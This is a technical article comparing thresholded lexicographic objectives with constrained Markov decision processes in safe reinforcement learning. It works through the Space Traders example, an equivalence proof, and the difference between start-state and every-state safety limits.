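# Thresholded lexicographic objectives and constrained MDPs compared

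## The two formulations and a small example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. Designers often have goals for the agent that conflict. For example, a delivery robot should be quick, but it should also avoid running into people. The simplest approach is to combine both goals into one score, with a weight that sets how many seconds of delay count as much as one collision. Thresholded lexicographic objectives and constrained Markov decision processes are two alternatives to the single score. With a thresholded lexicographic objective, the designer sets a level of safety and gives reaching it priority over everything else. Task performance decides only between ways of acting that do equally well at reaching that level. With a constrained Markov decision process, the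 designer asks for the best task performance that keeps some quantity, such as the expected number of collisions, within a limit.

The two formulations select the same behavior in many problems, but they come from separate literatures with separate algorithms, and they can select different behavior. The clearest case is a safety level that no behavior can reach. The constrained problem then has no solution, while the lexicographic objective still ranks the options.

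### Markov decision processes, policies and returns

Both formulations build on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent in an uncertain environment. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the probability of reaching each next state after a given action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A start distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state, and an episode is one run from start to end.

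A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Under a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same action in a given state, while under a randomized policy it draws its action from a probability distribution fixed for that state.

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often discounted by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Since transitions are random, the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes. The usual measure of a policy is therefore its expected return, the average over all episodes it could produce, weighted by their probability.

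An agent with a safety concern needs two reward functions, a safety reward r_S and a task reward r_R. Every policy π then has a safety return and a task return:

J_S(π) = E_π[ Σ γ^t r_S(t) ]

J_R(π) = E_π[ Σ γ^t r_R(t) ]

Here r_S(t) and r_R(t) are the rewards at step t, the sum runs over the steps of the episode, and E_π is the expectation when the agent follows π from the start distribution. Higher values of J_S and J_R are better, so a policy that is higher on both is the better choice. When one policy is safer and the other gets more done, the designer has to supply a rule for choosing between them.

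### Strict and thresholded lexicographic orders

A strict lexicographic order ranks policies by J_S and uses J_R only to break exact ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) intend this order for a critical safety requirement, where even an infinitesimal gain outranks a large gain in the second objective. Their argument rests on an axiom they call Safety First, under which adding any probability of an infinitely bad outcome to a prospect, however small, makes it worse than every prospect without that outcome. They accept that such orders suit only objectives that nobody would trade against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

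The strict order has a practical drawback. Two different policies seldom have exactly the same safety return, so the task return hardly ever decides anything. A threshold τ, the required level of J_S, deals with this by making all safety above that level count as equal. In the thresholded lexicographic order, π ranks above π′ if

min(J_S(π), τ) > min(J_S(π′), τ),

or if the two minimums are equal and J_R(π) > J_R(π′).

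The min() clips the safety return at τ. Suppose τ = 10. If two policies have safety returns of 12 and 15, both count as 10, and the task return decides between them. If the safety returns are 9 and 15, the 15 counts as 10, and the safer policy ranks higher whatever its task return. The safer policy also ranks higher when the returns are 9 and 8, although neither reaches 10. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines the same comparison for any number of objectives, each with its own threshold except the last. If τ is at or above the highest attainable J_S, clipping changes nothing, and the comparison is the strict lexicographic order.

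A threshold is feasible if at least one allowed policy meets it. A maximum-safety policy has the highest attainable J_S and, among policies that tie on J_S, the highest J_R, so it ranks first in the strict order. Designers can also set the threshold relative to the best attainable safety, as τ = max J_S − slack. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveler who must arrive within 30 minutes has a threshold, and one who accepts a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible has a slack.

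The clipped comparison goes back to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a constrained problem in which a hungry ass stands midway between two plates of food, and when it goes to eat from one, the food on the other may be stolen. A reasonable compromise is to minimize thefts, subject to the ass eating at least the critical amount it needs to stay alive. Gábor and colleagues clip the expected food intake at that amount, compare policies on clipped intake first, and compare thefts only when the clipped intakes tie. They clip because a lower-ranked criterion is useful only if the main one has several solutions, and clipping creates them. For computation, they replace the clipped intake with a lower bound defined by a step-by-step equation. In a 2004 revision, which corrects a problem with the original conversion, they warn that this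 approximation may lose optimal solutions. *LPPG-RL* (2025), a paper on a newer algorithm, traces lexicographic reinforcement learning back to this work and credits Skalse and colleagues (2022) with a unified thresholded framework.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions to an MDP, with a limit on each. For a single cost c, write J_C(π) for its expected total under π. The problem is then to

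maximize J_R(π) over the policies with J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget. Work on safe reinforcement learning commonly uses this form. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) the reward measures task performance and the cost measures safety. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same problem with episodes of fixed length and costs that are never negative.

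A change of sign turns a threshold into a budget. Define the cost as the negative of the safety reward, c = −r_S. Then J_C = −J_S, and multiplying an inequality by −1 reverses it:

J_S(π) ≥ τ is the same condition as −J_S(π) ≤ −τ, which is J_C(π) ≤ d with d = −τ.

If a robot receives a safety reward of −1 for each collision, and there is no discounting, a threshold of −3 becomes a budget of three collisions per episode on average. Some authors, such as Szepesvári (2020) in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, skip this conversion and write the constraints in reward form, requiring expected returns from a given start distribution to be at least some threshold. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* has a separate discount factor for cost, so the sign change is exact only if the safety return uses that same factor.

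The standard reference on constrained MDPs is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). It covers engineering problems, typically with a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimizes one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Such problems predate the book, and Gábor and colleagues cite work on them from 1972.

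### What designers hope to gain

Both formulations are appealing largely because the designer no longer has to find weights. Tercan and Prabhu grant that a weighted sum can be the right choice when, for example, all the objectives have a monetary value. Usually, though, objectives come in units that can't be compared, like money, time and carbon emissions. *LexiSafe* (2026), which presents a lexicographic method for learning from recorded data, describes a task with one cost for crashes and another for speed. With a small weight on crashes, the weighted agent frequently violated the crash constraint to collect more reward, and finding workable weights took a sensitive search for each task. The lexicographic method instead trained in phases, in one version on crashes first, then speed, then task reward.

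A lexicographic order also ranks multiple safety objectives by priority. Tercan and Prabhu note that a CMDP can't rank its constraints by importance. This is harmless as long as some policy satisfies them all. When none does, the lexicographic order specifies which requirement to give up first.

The CMDP's appeal is more mathematical. Szepesvári shows that, with finitely many states and randomized policies allowed, the task return and the constraints are all linear in the discounted frequencies with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there. With a common discount factor, the problem is therefore a linear program, for which efficient methods have long existed.

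The designer still has to choose a number, though. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), on agents that learn to respect explicit norms, describes thresholded selection as more controversial than plain lexicographic selection because the threshold may be somewhat arbitrary. The same criticism applies to a CMDP budget.

### Space Traders

Space Traders is a decision problem small enough to solve by hand. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley devised it to expose a failure in a family of learning algorithms (*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Ding, Vamplew and colleagues later ran experiments on it (*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, 2024).

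The agent starts at its home planet, state A, carries a shipment to another planet, state B, and must return home with the payment. On each leg, it chooses one of three actions. Indirect is a slow route that avoids space pirates and always works. Direct is faster, but pirates may intercept the ship. Teleport takes no time but fails more often than Direct. A failure on either leg ends the episode.

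The agent receives a success reward of 1 for arriving home with the payment and 0 for everything else, and a time reward equal to minus the time each leg takes. Without discounting, the expected total success reward is the probability that the mission succeeds. That probability can serve as the safety return J_S, and negative travel time as the task return J_R. Each pair of rewards in the table gives success first and time second.

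| State | Action | Probability of success | Rewards on success | Rewards on failure | Mean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Indirect | 1.00 | (0, −12) | none | (0, −12) |
| A | Direct | 0.90 | (0, −6) | (0, −1) | (0, −5.5) |
| A | Teleport | 0.85 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | Indirect | 1.00 | (1, −10) | none | (1, −10) |
| B | Direct | 0.90 | (1, −8) | (0, −7) | (0.9, −7.9) |
| B | Teleport | 0.85 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.85, 0) |

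With three actions in each of two states, there are nine deterministic policies. Each has a two-letter name giving the action at A and then the action at B. For example, DI means Direct out and Indirect back. Under DI, the ship reaches B with probability 0.9 and the Indirect leg never fails, so J_S = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The outward leg takes 5.5 time units on average (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1). The leg home takes 10, but only in the 90% of episodes that reach B, so it adds 9 to the average, giving J_R = −14.5. The same arithmetic gives the other eight rows.

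| Policy | J_S (probability of success) | J_R (negative expected time) | Meets τ = 0.88 | Rank in the thresholded order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1.00 | −22 | yes | 3 |
| ID | 0.90 | −19.9 | yes | 2 |
| IT | 0.85 | −12 | no | 5 |
| DI | 0.90 | −14.5 | yes | 1 |
| DD | 0.81 | −12.61 | no | 6 |
| DT | 0.765 | −5.5 | no | 7 |
| TI | 0.85 | −8.5 | no | 4 |
| TD | 0.765 | −6.715 | no | 8 |
| TT | 0.7225 | 0 | no | 9 |

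A successful DI trip takes 16 time units, while one that pirates end on the way out takes 1. Early failure therefore improves the task return, which is a good reason not to choose a policy by J_R alone.

Vamplew and colleagues set the goal of minimizing time with at least an 88% chance of success, so τ = 0.88. The thresholded lexicographic order clips the safety returns of II, ID and DI to 0.88 and leaves the lower returns of the other six policies unchanged, so those three tie for first on safety. DI then wins because it has the highest task return of the three, −14.5 against −19.9 and −22.

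Now the same problem as a CMDP. The cost is the negative of the success reward and the budget is d = −0.88. Adding 1 to both sides gives a more natural reading, a failure probability of at most 0.12. II has an expected cost of −1, and ID and DI have −0.9, so all three are within the budget. The other six have costs of −0.85 or higher and are over it. Among the three that remain DI again has the highest task return, and the formulations agree, as they do whenever the threshold is feasible and both apply it to the same returns and the same set of policies. (The formula in Vamplew and colleagues asks for strictly more than 0.88, while Ding and colleagues write "equal or above". No deterministic policy sits at exactly 0.88, so the difference has no effect.)

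The ranking column has no counterpart in the CMDP, where the six policies over budget are infeasible. The thresholded order still ranks these six, with TI first and TT last, even though TT takes no time.

The strict lexicographic order instead selects II, the maximum-safety policy, which is certain to succeed and has a travel time of 22. It takes 7.5 time units longer than DI and raises the success probability from 0.9 to 1. A threshold of 0.88 is equivalent to a slack of 0.12 from that maximum.

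Vamplew and colleagues point out that a weighted sum cannot produce DI. Suppose success is worth w time units, so that each policy scores w × J_S + J_R. DI beats TI only if its extra 0.05 of success outweighs 6 time units, which requires w above 120. DI beats II only if the 7.5 time units it saves outweigh the 0.1 of success it gives up, which requires w below 75. No weight meets both conditions. DI is the best choice only among deterministic policies, because a random draw between TI and II at the start of each episode, with suitable probabilities, beats it on both returns.

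## When the two formulations have the same solutions

In Space Traders, DI both ranked first in the thresholded lexicographic order and solved the CMDP, which is an instance of a general result.

### The result and its proof

Let Π be the set of allowed policies, and suppose at least one policy in Π has J_S ≥ τ. Then a policy is best in the thresholded lexicographic order (no policy in Π ranks above it) if and only if it maximizes J_R over the policies in Π with J_C ≤ d, where d = −τ.

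The proof starts from the clipped return, min(J_S, τ), which never exceeds τ and equals τ exactly when J_S ≥ τ. Since some policy meets the threshold, τ is the highest clipped return in Π. Let F be the set of policies that attain this maximum. F is also the set of policies within the CMDP's budget, because J_S ≥ τ and J_C ≤ −τ are the same condition.

Suppose π* is best in the thresholded order. Then π* is in F, since otherwise every policy in F would rank above it. All policies in F tie on clipped safety, so the order ranks them by task return, J_R, and none can have a higher J_R than π*. So π* solves the CMDP.

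Now suppose π* solves the CMDP, so π* is in F. Any policy outside F has a clipped return below τ, so it ranks below π*. Any policy in F ties with π* on safety and has no higher task return. So no policy ranks above π*, which completes the proof.

If Π is infinite, J_R may have no maximum over F, and then neither formulation has a solution. The proof uses no special properties of Markov decision processes, since J_S and J_R could be any two numbers assigned to each policy. *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (Geibel, 2006) distinguishes problems that limit the expected return from problems that limit the probability of a bad single run. The result covers both, as long as the lexicographic order clips the same quantity that the CMDP limits.

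### What happens when a condition fails

If the threshold is infeasible, the CMDP has no solution, while the thresholded order still ranks the maximum-safety policy first.

The policies must also be the same, and in practice they often differ. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers only deterministic policies, whereas the linear program for a CMDP can return a randomized one. Suppose a lexicographic algorithm searches the nine deterministic policies of Space Traders and a CMDP solver may also randomize. The lexicographic algorithm finds DI, with J_R = −14.5. The CMDP solver can do better by choosing Teleport on the way out with probability 0.8 and Indirect with probability 0.2, then always taking Indirect home:

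J_S = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.88

J_R = 0.8 × (−8.5) + 0.2 × (−22) = −11.2

The randomized policy meets the threshold and saves 3.3 time units on average. The thresholded order would also rank it above DI if the lexicographic algorithm included it in its search.

The two formulations must also limit the same quantity. In the result above, that quantity is the expected return from the start distribution, but many lexicographic algorithms compare clipped values state by state. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes its approach as conservative because it checks the constraints from every possible initial state. A policy that meets a limit from every state also meets it on average over starting states, but, as Geibel points out, a policy that meets it on average can violate it from some states. The algorithm may therefore return a policy that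 satisfies the CMDP's constraints but has a lower task return than the CMDP's solution.

The step-by-step equation of Gábor and colleagues can also reject policies that meet the requirement, because it clips at every step. Suppose the required return is 8, there is no discounting, and the first step gives no reward but leads with equal probability to a state worth 20 or a state worth 0. The expected return is 10, so the policy meets the requirement. But the step-by-step calculation clips the 20 to 8, so the average is 4 and the policy appears to fail. Geibel suggests clipping at a level above the required one so that more policies pass. In this example, clipping at 16 gives an average of exactly 8.

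With more than one threshold, the two formulations have the same solutions only if some policy meets all the thresholds at once. Otherwise the CMDP again has no solution, and the lexicographic solution depends on how the designer ranked the thresholds.

### The strict order as a CMDP

The best attainable safety return is m = max J_S. When τ = m, the thresholded order is the same as the strict order. This threshold is feasible because a maximum-safety policy meets it, so the result applies, and a policy is best in the strict order exactly when it solves the CMDP with budget d = −m. In Space Traders, m = 1, and II is the only policy within the budget d = −1.

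In an appendix, Shakerinava and colleagues give an example of this agreement. They compare the constrained and strict lexicographic methods with a penalty method that minimizes a weighted sum of task cost and risk.

In their example, an agent has to reach a target, and an unsafe region lies in the way. The task cost is the length of the path, and the risk is the portion of the path inside the region. The lexicographic method gives a path around the region, while the penalty method gives a shorter path through it. The constrained method can give either one, depending on the risk limit. A limit of zero gives the same detour as the lexicographic method, and a limit above zero gives a path that is partly inside the region.

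A limit of zero works because a path with no risk exists. If the unsafe region surrounded the target, every path would carry some risk and a limit of zero would be infeasible. The lexicographic method would still find the path with the least risk, but the constrained method would find it only if the designer set the limit to exactly that path's risk.

In the path example, the smallest relaxation of the limit changes the solution, since the agent can always cut the corner a little. With a handful of separate policies, there is more room. Among the nine deterministic policies of Space Traders, any threshold above 0.90 and up to 1 makes II the solution of the CMDP. The same nine policies also show how much each method can reach:

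| Method | What the designer varies | Policies it can select |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | τ, from 0 to 1 | TT, DT, TI, DI, II |
| Penalty | the value of a success in time units | TT, TI, II |
| Strict lexicographic | nothing | II |

The penalty method selects II once a success is worth more than 90 time units. So a large enough penalty also reproduces the strict order here, although finding the weight requires knowing the whole problem.

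This equivalence is consistent with another result from Shakerinava and colleagues. They prove that in a finite problem with discounting, the strict order always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. They contrast this with CMDPs, where the optimal policy may have to randomize and may depend on the start distribution. The strict order corresponds to only one budget, d = −m, and at that budget the CMDP also has a deterministic solution. At other budgets it may not. A thresholded order with a feasible τ below m may likewise require a policy that randomizes or depends on the start distribution, so adding a threshold to a strict order can lose the strict order's guarantees.

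### Slack as a CMDP with an unknown budget

In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) build slack into a lexicographic model. They say that CMDPs can also express slack and are potentially more general.

The translation follows from the definition τ = m − slack. This threshold is always feasible, since slack is never negative and a maximum-safety policy has J_S = m. The matching CMDP has the budget d = slack − m. The designer can choose the slack in advance, but m is unknown until someone solves for it, so the calculation has two stages:

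1. Maximize J_S with no constraint, and record the maximum m.
2. Maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ slack − m.

In Space Traders, the first stage gives m = 1. With a slack of 0.12, d = −0.88, and the second stage gives DI.

*Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) treats any number of objectives this way in stochastic shortest path problems (SSPs), where an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. A 2015 algorithm by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein minimizes the costs one at a time, in order of priority, while keeping earlier costs within their budgets. Each cost's minimum plus its slack becomes its budget in later stages.

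With three or more costs, the budgets interact. More slack on the first cost can lower the best attainable value of the second. Because the second cost's budget is that value plus a fixed slack, that budget becomes tighter, and the third cost may end up higher. A designer who sets the budgets directly avoids this interaction but could choose budgets that no policy can meet.

The stages share the same states and actions, so work on the first can speed up the rest. Miura and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car with costs for time, changes of velocity and entering unsafe places. On an open track with 74,636 states and a slack of 0.1 on each of the first two costs, solving linear programs over all the states took 362 seconds, while a search that reused estimates from the first stage took 26 seconds and generated fewer than 2,000 states. On another track, the search generated about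 half the states and, at the two smaller slack settings, was hardly faster than linear programming.

All this assumes that the slack applies to the expected return from the start state. The original algorithm of Wray and colleagues instead limits the loss from each action, allowing an action in a state only if its value is within (1 − γ) × slack of the best action's value. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 10, no single action may lose more than 0.1. This keeps the total loss within the slack even in the worst case, but it excludes many other policies that would stay within it. According to Miura and colleagues, the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one.

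### Several ranked thresholds

Tercan and Prabhu observe that with several thresholds, the ranking has no effect on the optimal policy if some policy meets every threshold. The proof above also applies. The highest clipped returns equal the thresholds, so all policies that meet every threshold tie, and the last objective decides among them. A single CMDP with all the thresholds as constraints therefore has the same solutions.

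When the thresholds conflict, one proposal is to solve a series of CMDPs. The designer first checks whether any policy meets the most important threshold, then adds the next threshold in rank and checks again, continuing until no policy meets them all. This gives the largest k for which some policy meets the k most important thresholds together. The number of CMDPs grows linearly with the number of objectives. Binary search would need fewer, because a policy that meets a set of thresholds still meets the rest when the designer removes the lowest-ranked one.

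Even after k is found, the order still favors policies that come closer to threshold k + 1, although it is out of reach, and lower-ranked thresholds still matter if policies tie. The complete series therefore takes the objectives with thresholds in order of rank. Each step maximizes one objective's return subject to the limits set so far, then sets that objective's limit at its threshold or at the maximum, whichever is lower. The last step maximizes the final objective within all the limits.

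Each stage keeps exactly the policies that are best on the objectives up to that point, so the last stage gives the best policies in the thresholded order. Every problem in the series is feasible. With a single safety threshold there are two problems, and the limit in the second is min(τ, m). Every thresholded lexicographic solution therefore solves some CMDP, although the designer may not know that CMDP's limit beforehand.

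Adding a limit of 12 on expected time to Space Traders is enough to show the effect of rank. The chance of success must still be at least 0.88, and the final objective is to take as little time as possible. The example covers only deterministic policies.

- **Success ranked first.** II, ID and DI meet the success threshold, but none of them also meets the time limit, so k = 1. The quickest of the three is DI at 14.5, and DI ranks first.
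- **Time ranked first.** IT, TI, DT, TD and TT meet the time limit, and none reaches 0.88. The highest success probability among them is 0.85, which IT and TI share. TI takes 8.5 time units and IT takes 12, so TI ranks first.

A CMDP with both limits has no solution. If the designer relaxes the time limit to 15, DI meets both limits, ranks first in either order, and solves the CMDP.

Some methods for constrained problems give up constraints when they conflict, but choose which ones by something other than their rank. Tercan and Prabhu describe a gradient method by Uchibe and Doya that ignores the most violated constraints until it finds a workable direction for the next update. They consider this unacceptable when the constraints are ranked, since the most violated constraint could also be the most important.

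### How different are the two kinds of optimization?

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes lexicographic optimization of two rewards as "qualitatively different" from maximizing one reward under a constraint on the other, and concludes that the two kinds of algorithm will not in general find the same policies. This appears to contradict the equivalence above.

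The paper's lexicographic problem is the strict one, though it also defines a version with slack, meaning a tolerance below each maximum. Tercan and Prabhu set the paper aside because neither version has an absolute threshold above which all returns count as equal. The constrained algorithms in the comparison, by contrast, use limits that the designer supplies.

A CMDP with a budget τ fixed in advance cannot always reproduce a strict lexicographic order. Suppose pirates close the Indirect route on the outward leg of Space Traders, which removes II, ID and IT. The best attainable success probability falls from 1 to 0.90, and the strict order now ranks DI first instead of II. On the original map, the CMDP selects II only if τ is above 0.90. On the new map, no policy meets such a threshold, so no single τ reproduces the strict order on both maps.

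Each map on its own does have a suitable budget, the one that corresponds to m, but the designer has to know m beforehand to set it. The lexicographic form does not require this knowledge. Skalse and colleagues prefer it for much the same reason: a designer may want a policy to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe the environment allows it to be. This reason does not apply to a thresholded order with a feasible τ, which has the same solutions as the CMDP on every map where τ remains feasible.

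One of their algorithms uses this connection. It maximizes each objective subject to constraints that keep every higher-ranked objective within a small tolerance of the value it has already reached. The tolerance is needed because the algorithm uses Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on the constraints, and requires that some policy satisfy the constraints with room to spare. No policy can do so when the limit is exactly m. The tolerance shrinks toward zero during training, so the algorithm approaches the strict order through a series of constrained problems whose limits it learns.

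The experiments are weaker evidence of a difference between the objectives. In a task where a cart must stay inside a safe region, two lexicographic algorithms, LA2C and LPPO, had lower cost and less reward than two of the constrained algorithms, as one would expect from a strict order. But a third lexicographic algorithm, LDQN, had the same objective and collected the most reward of all the safer policies. In a grid task with unsafe squares, LDQN was instead the safest algorithm and earned no reward, while LA2C and LPPO earned the most. Because algorithms with the same objective differed this much, we can't tell from these results how much of the gap between the lexicographic and constrained algorithms comes from the objective.

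## Applying the limit at the start or in every state

A CMDP limits expected cost averaged over starting states, while lexicographic Q-learning compares each action's estimated value with the threshold in every state it visits. The two methods can therefore return different policies for the same threshold, even if the threshold is feasible and both search the same set of policies.

### What each limit requires

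Write J_S(π, s) for the expected safety return when the agent starts in state s and follows π, and μ(s) for the probability that an episode begins in s. The start-state limit is

Σ μ(s) J_S(π, s) ≥ τ,

where the sum runs over all states. The every-state limit is

J_S(π, s) ≥ τ for every state s.

The every-state limit is stricter, so the best task return under it is never higher and is often lower.

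Q-learning estimates, for each action in each state, the return the agent can expect from taking that action and then following its current policy. A lexicographic version keeps separate estimates for safety and for the task. In each state, it discards the actions whose safety estimate is below the threshold τ and takes the remaining action with the best task estimate. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa write in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this method "actually solves" the problem in which the limit applies in every state, even when the designer began with a limit at the start state.

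Both formulations can apply the limit at the start or in every state. To apply it in every state, a designer can write a CMDP with one constraint per state, or a thresholded order that clips the safety return from the worst state. The equivalence in the previous section holds for any quantity that both formulations limit, so these two versions have the same solutions whenever some policy meets the limit in every state.

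### A two-state example

Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows the size of the difference with a two-state example. In the left state, the agent can stay or move right. In the right state, it can only stay.

| Transition | Task reward | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
| Stay right | 1 | 1 |

The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts, and the threshold is τ = 0. Let β be the probability of starting on the left, and p the probability that the policy stays there. Then

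J_S = β(p − 1) + (1 − β)

J_R = β(1 − p) + (1 − β)

Suppose β = 0.6. The start-state limit requires 0.6(p − 1) + 0.4 ≥ 0, so p must be at least 1/3. Since J_R falls as p rises, p = 1/3 is best, and J_R = 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 = 0.8. Under this policy, the expected safety return is −2/3 from the left and 1 from the right. The weighted average is 0, so the policy meets the limit even though its expected safety return is below the threshold in the 60% of episodes that start on the left.

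The every-state limit applies to the left state on its own. The safety return from there is p − 1, which reaches 0 only if p = 1, so the agent must always stay left, and J_R drops to 0.4.

The best policy under the start-state limit also changes with the start distribution. For β of 0.5 or more, it is p = (2β − 1)/β:

| β | Best p, start-state limit | J_R, start-state limit | J_R, every-state limit (p = 1) |
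|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 3/4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, where β = 0.5, the best policy always moves right. This policy is deterministic and still earns twice as much as staying, so randomization isn't the cause of the gap.

A policy that meets the safety threshold under one start distribution can miss it under another. If the designer assumes β = 0.6 but 80% of episodes begin on the left, the policy with p = 1/3 has a safety return of 0.8 × (−2/3) + 0.2 = −1/3, which is below the threshold. If the designer instead assumes β = 0.8 and the true value is 0.6, the resulting policy is safe but has a task return of 0.55, when 0.8 was achievable. Always staying left meets the threshold at every β.

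This dependence is common. Dolgov and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, credit Kallenberg (1983) with the general result that a constrained problem may have no single policy that is best for every start distribution. A designer who sets a start-state limit should therefore specify the start distribution as carefully as the threshold.

### Choosing each action in isolation

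Lexicographic Q-learning can also give a different result from a CMDP because it searches for one policy that is best from every state. This cause is unrelated to how strict the limit is. In Space Traders, the search leads to a poor choice, and Vamplew and colleagues work through the case with τ = 0.88.

For a ship at B, Teleport has a success probability of 0.85, so the agent discards it. Direct (0.90) and Indirect (1.00) both pass. Direct takes 7.9 time units on average and Indirect takes 10, so the agent selects Direct. With that choice fixed, the estimates at A are:

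| Action at A | Probability of success | Negative expected time | Meets τ = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 0.90 | −19.9 | yes |
| Direct | 0.81 | −12.61 | no |
| Teleport | 0.765 | −6.715 | no |

Only Indirect passes, so the agent ends up with ID. DI has the same probability of success and takes 5.4 time units less.

DI meets the every-state limit, since it succeeds with probability 0.90 from A and 1.00 from B. (The limit must exclude states where the mission has already failed, because no policy can succeed from them.) DI is not chosen because another policy is better for a ship that starts at B.

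Compared with II, which takes Indirect both ways, changing either leg to Direct lowers the probability of success by 0.1, and the threshold allows only one such change. The change saves 7.5 time units on the way out and 2.1 on the way home. Because the agent settles the choice at B first, it uses its one change on the way home, where it saves less time.

ID is 2.1 time units quicker than DI from B and 5.4 slower from A, so it would have the better average if more than 72% of episodes began at B. The best policy therefore depends on the start distribution, even among the deterministic policies that meet the limit in every state.

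Giuseppi and Pietrabissa therefore describe only part of the difference. They state that the lexicographically optimal policy solves the every-state problem if some policy meets the every-state limit. When every episode begins at A, the deterministic solution of that problem is DI, but choosing actions state by state gives ID.

A common fix for algorithms of this kind is to let the agent consider the rewards it has received so far. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this doesn't help here, because every ship that reaches B has received a success reward of 0, whichever route it took.

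The same procedure may also never settle on a policy. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) look for a deterministic policy that takes the best safe action in every state, or the least unsafe action where no safe one exists. In their example, an agent has a failure state on its left and a middle state on its right, with the goal beyond the middle state. The agent moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the middle state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise comes back. Each step has a reward of −1, so going left earns more total reward because it tends to end the episode sooner. The probability of failure must be at most 0.85.

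| Current policy | Estimated failure probability, left | Estimated failure probability, right |
|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Always go left | 0.89 | 0.73 |

An agent that currently goes right estimates 0.82 for going left, which is within the limit, so it switches to left. Once it always goes left, the estimate rises to 0.89, which is over the limit, so it switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. The 0.82 estimate is too low because it is calculated as if the agent goes left once and then goes right on every later visit.

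Lee and colleagues trace the fault to the comparison with a fixed limit. They want a policy that only has to outperform actions no riskier than its own choice in the same state. An agent that goes right has a failure probability of 0.59, so under this rule it would reject going left, where the probability is 0.82, and keep going right. Their algorithm uses recursive constraints to prevent the oscillation, and a faster approximate version errs on the side of safety. They also warn that with some training settings the oscillation looks like ordinary noise, so a designer could easily miss it.

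### The 2004 correction

The 1998 paper by Gábor and colleagues has a correction note, dated 05/04/2004, on its first page. According to the note, Peter Geibel pointed out a problem with the original version's transformation of the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with several criteria. The note gives no further details, but the revised text shows how much of the transformation remains.

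Let u(s) = min(τ, J_S(π, s)) be the true clipped return from state s, with rewards that are never negative. The revised paper shows that

u(s) ≥ min(τ, r_S(s) + min(τ, γ Σ P(s′) u(s′))),

where r_S(s) is the immediate safety reward under π and P(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. Their step-by-step equation is this formula with an equals sign, and its solution v is never above u. If v(s) = τ, the policy really does meet the threshold from s. If v(s) is lower, the policy may still meet it.

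The cause can be a random first step, as in the previous section's example, or discounting alone. Suppose τ = 8, γ = 0.9, and the first step has no reward and leads to a state with value 9. The true return is 8.1, which meets the threshold. The equation clips the 9 to 8 before discounting it, which gives 7.2, so the policy appears to fail.

The paper also defines an optimal policy as one that attains the best possible value from every state at once. The same requirement leads to ID in Space Traders, and correcting the conversion does not remove it.

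Geibel later tested a version of the recursive method on 20 randomly generated problems with up to 50 states. Its results were acceptable but less stable than those of linear programming or a weighted sum, and it made worse trade-offs between return and constraint. The test may be unfair to the method, since the problems set a maximum cost and Gábor and colleagues designed their recursion for a minimum gain. Geibel left open how well the method performs on problems with a minimum gain.

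### What a start-state limit permits

The argument against start-state limits is that they let a policy behave badly in some situations if it behaves well enough in others. Vamplew and colleagues reproduce a planning problem by Bryce and colleagues that illustrates this. An opening action costs 1 and leads to branch 1 with probability 0.2 or to branch 2 with probability 0.8. The agent must minimize expected cost while succeeding with probability at least 0.6.

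| Branch | Plan | Probability of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expensive | 1.00 | 50 |
| 1 | Cheap | 0.50 | 10 |
| 2 | Expensive | 0.75 | 30 |
| 2 | Free | 0 | 0 |

An every-state limit requires the expensive plan on both branches, for an expected cost of 35 and a success probability of 0.8. A start-state limit allows the cheap plan on branch 1, which lowers the expected cost to 27 and the overall success probability to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7. A company that only counts successes over many missions should take the saving. If the branches represent two groups of patients, the smaller group might reasonably object to its success probability of 0.5.

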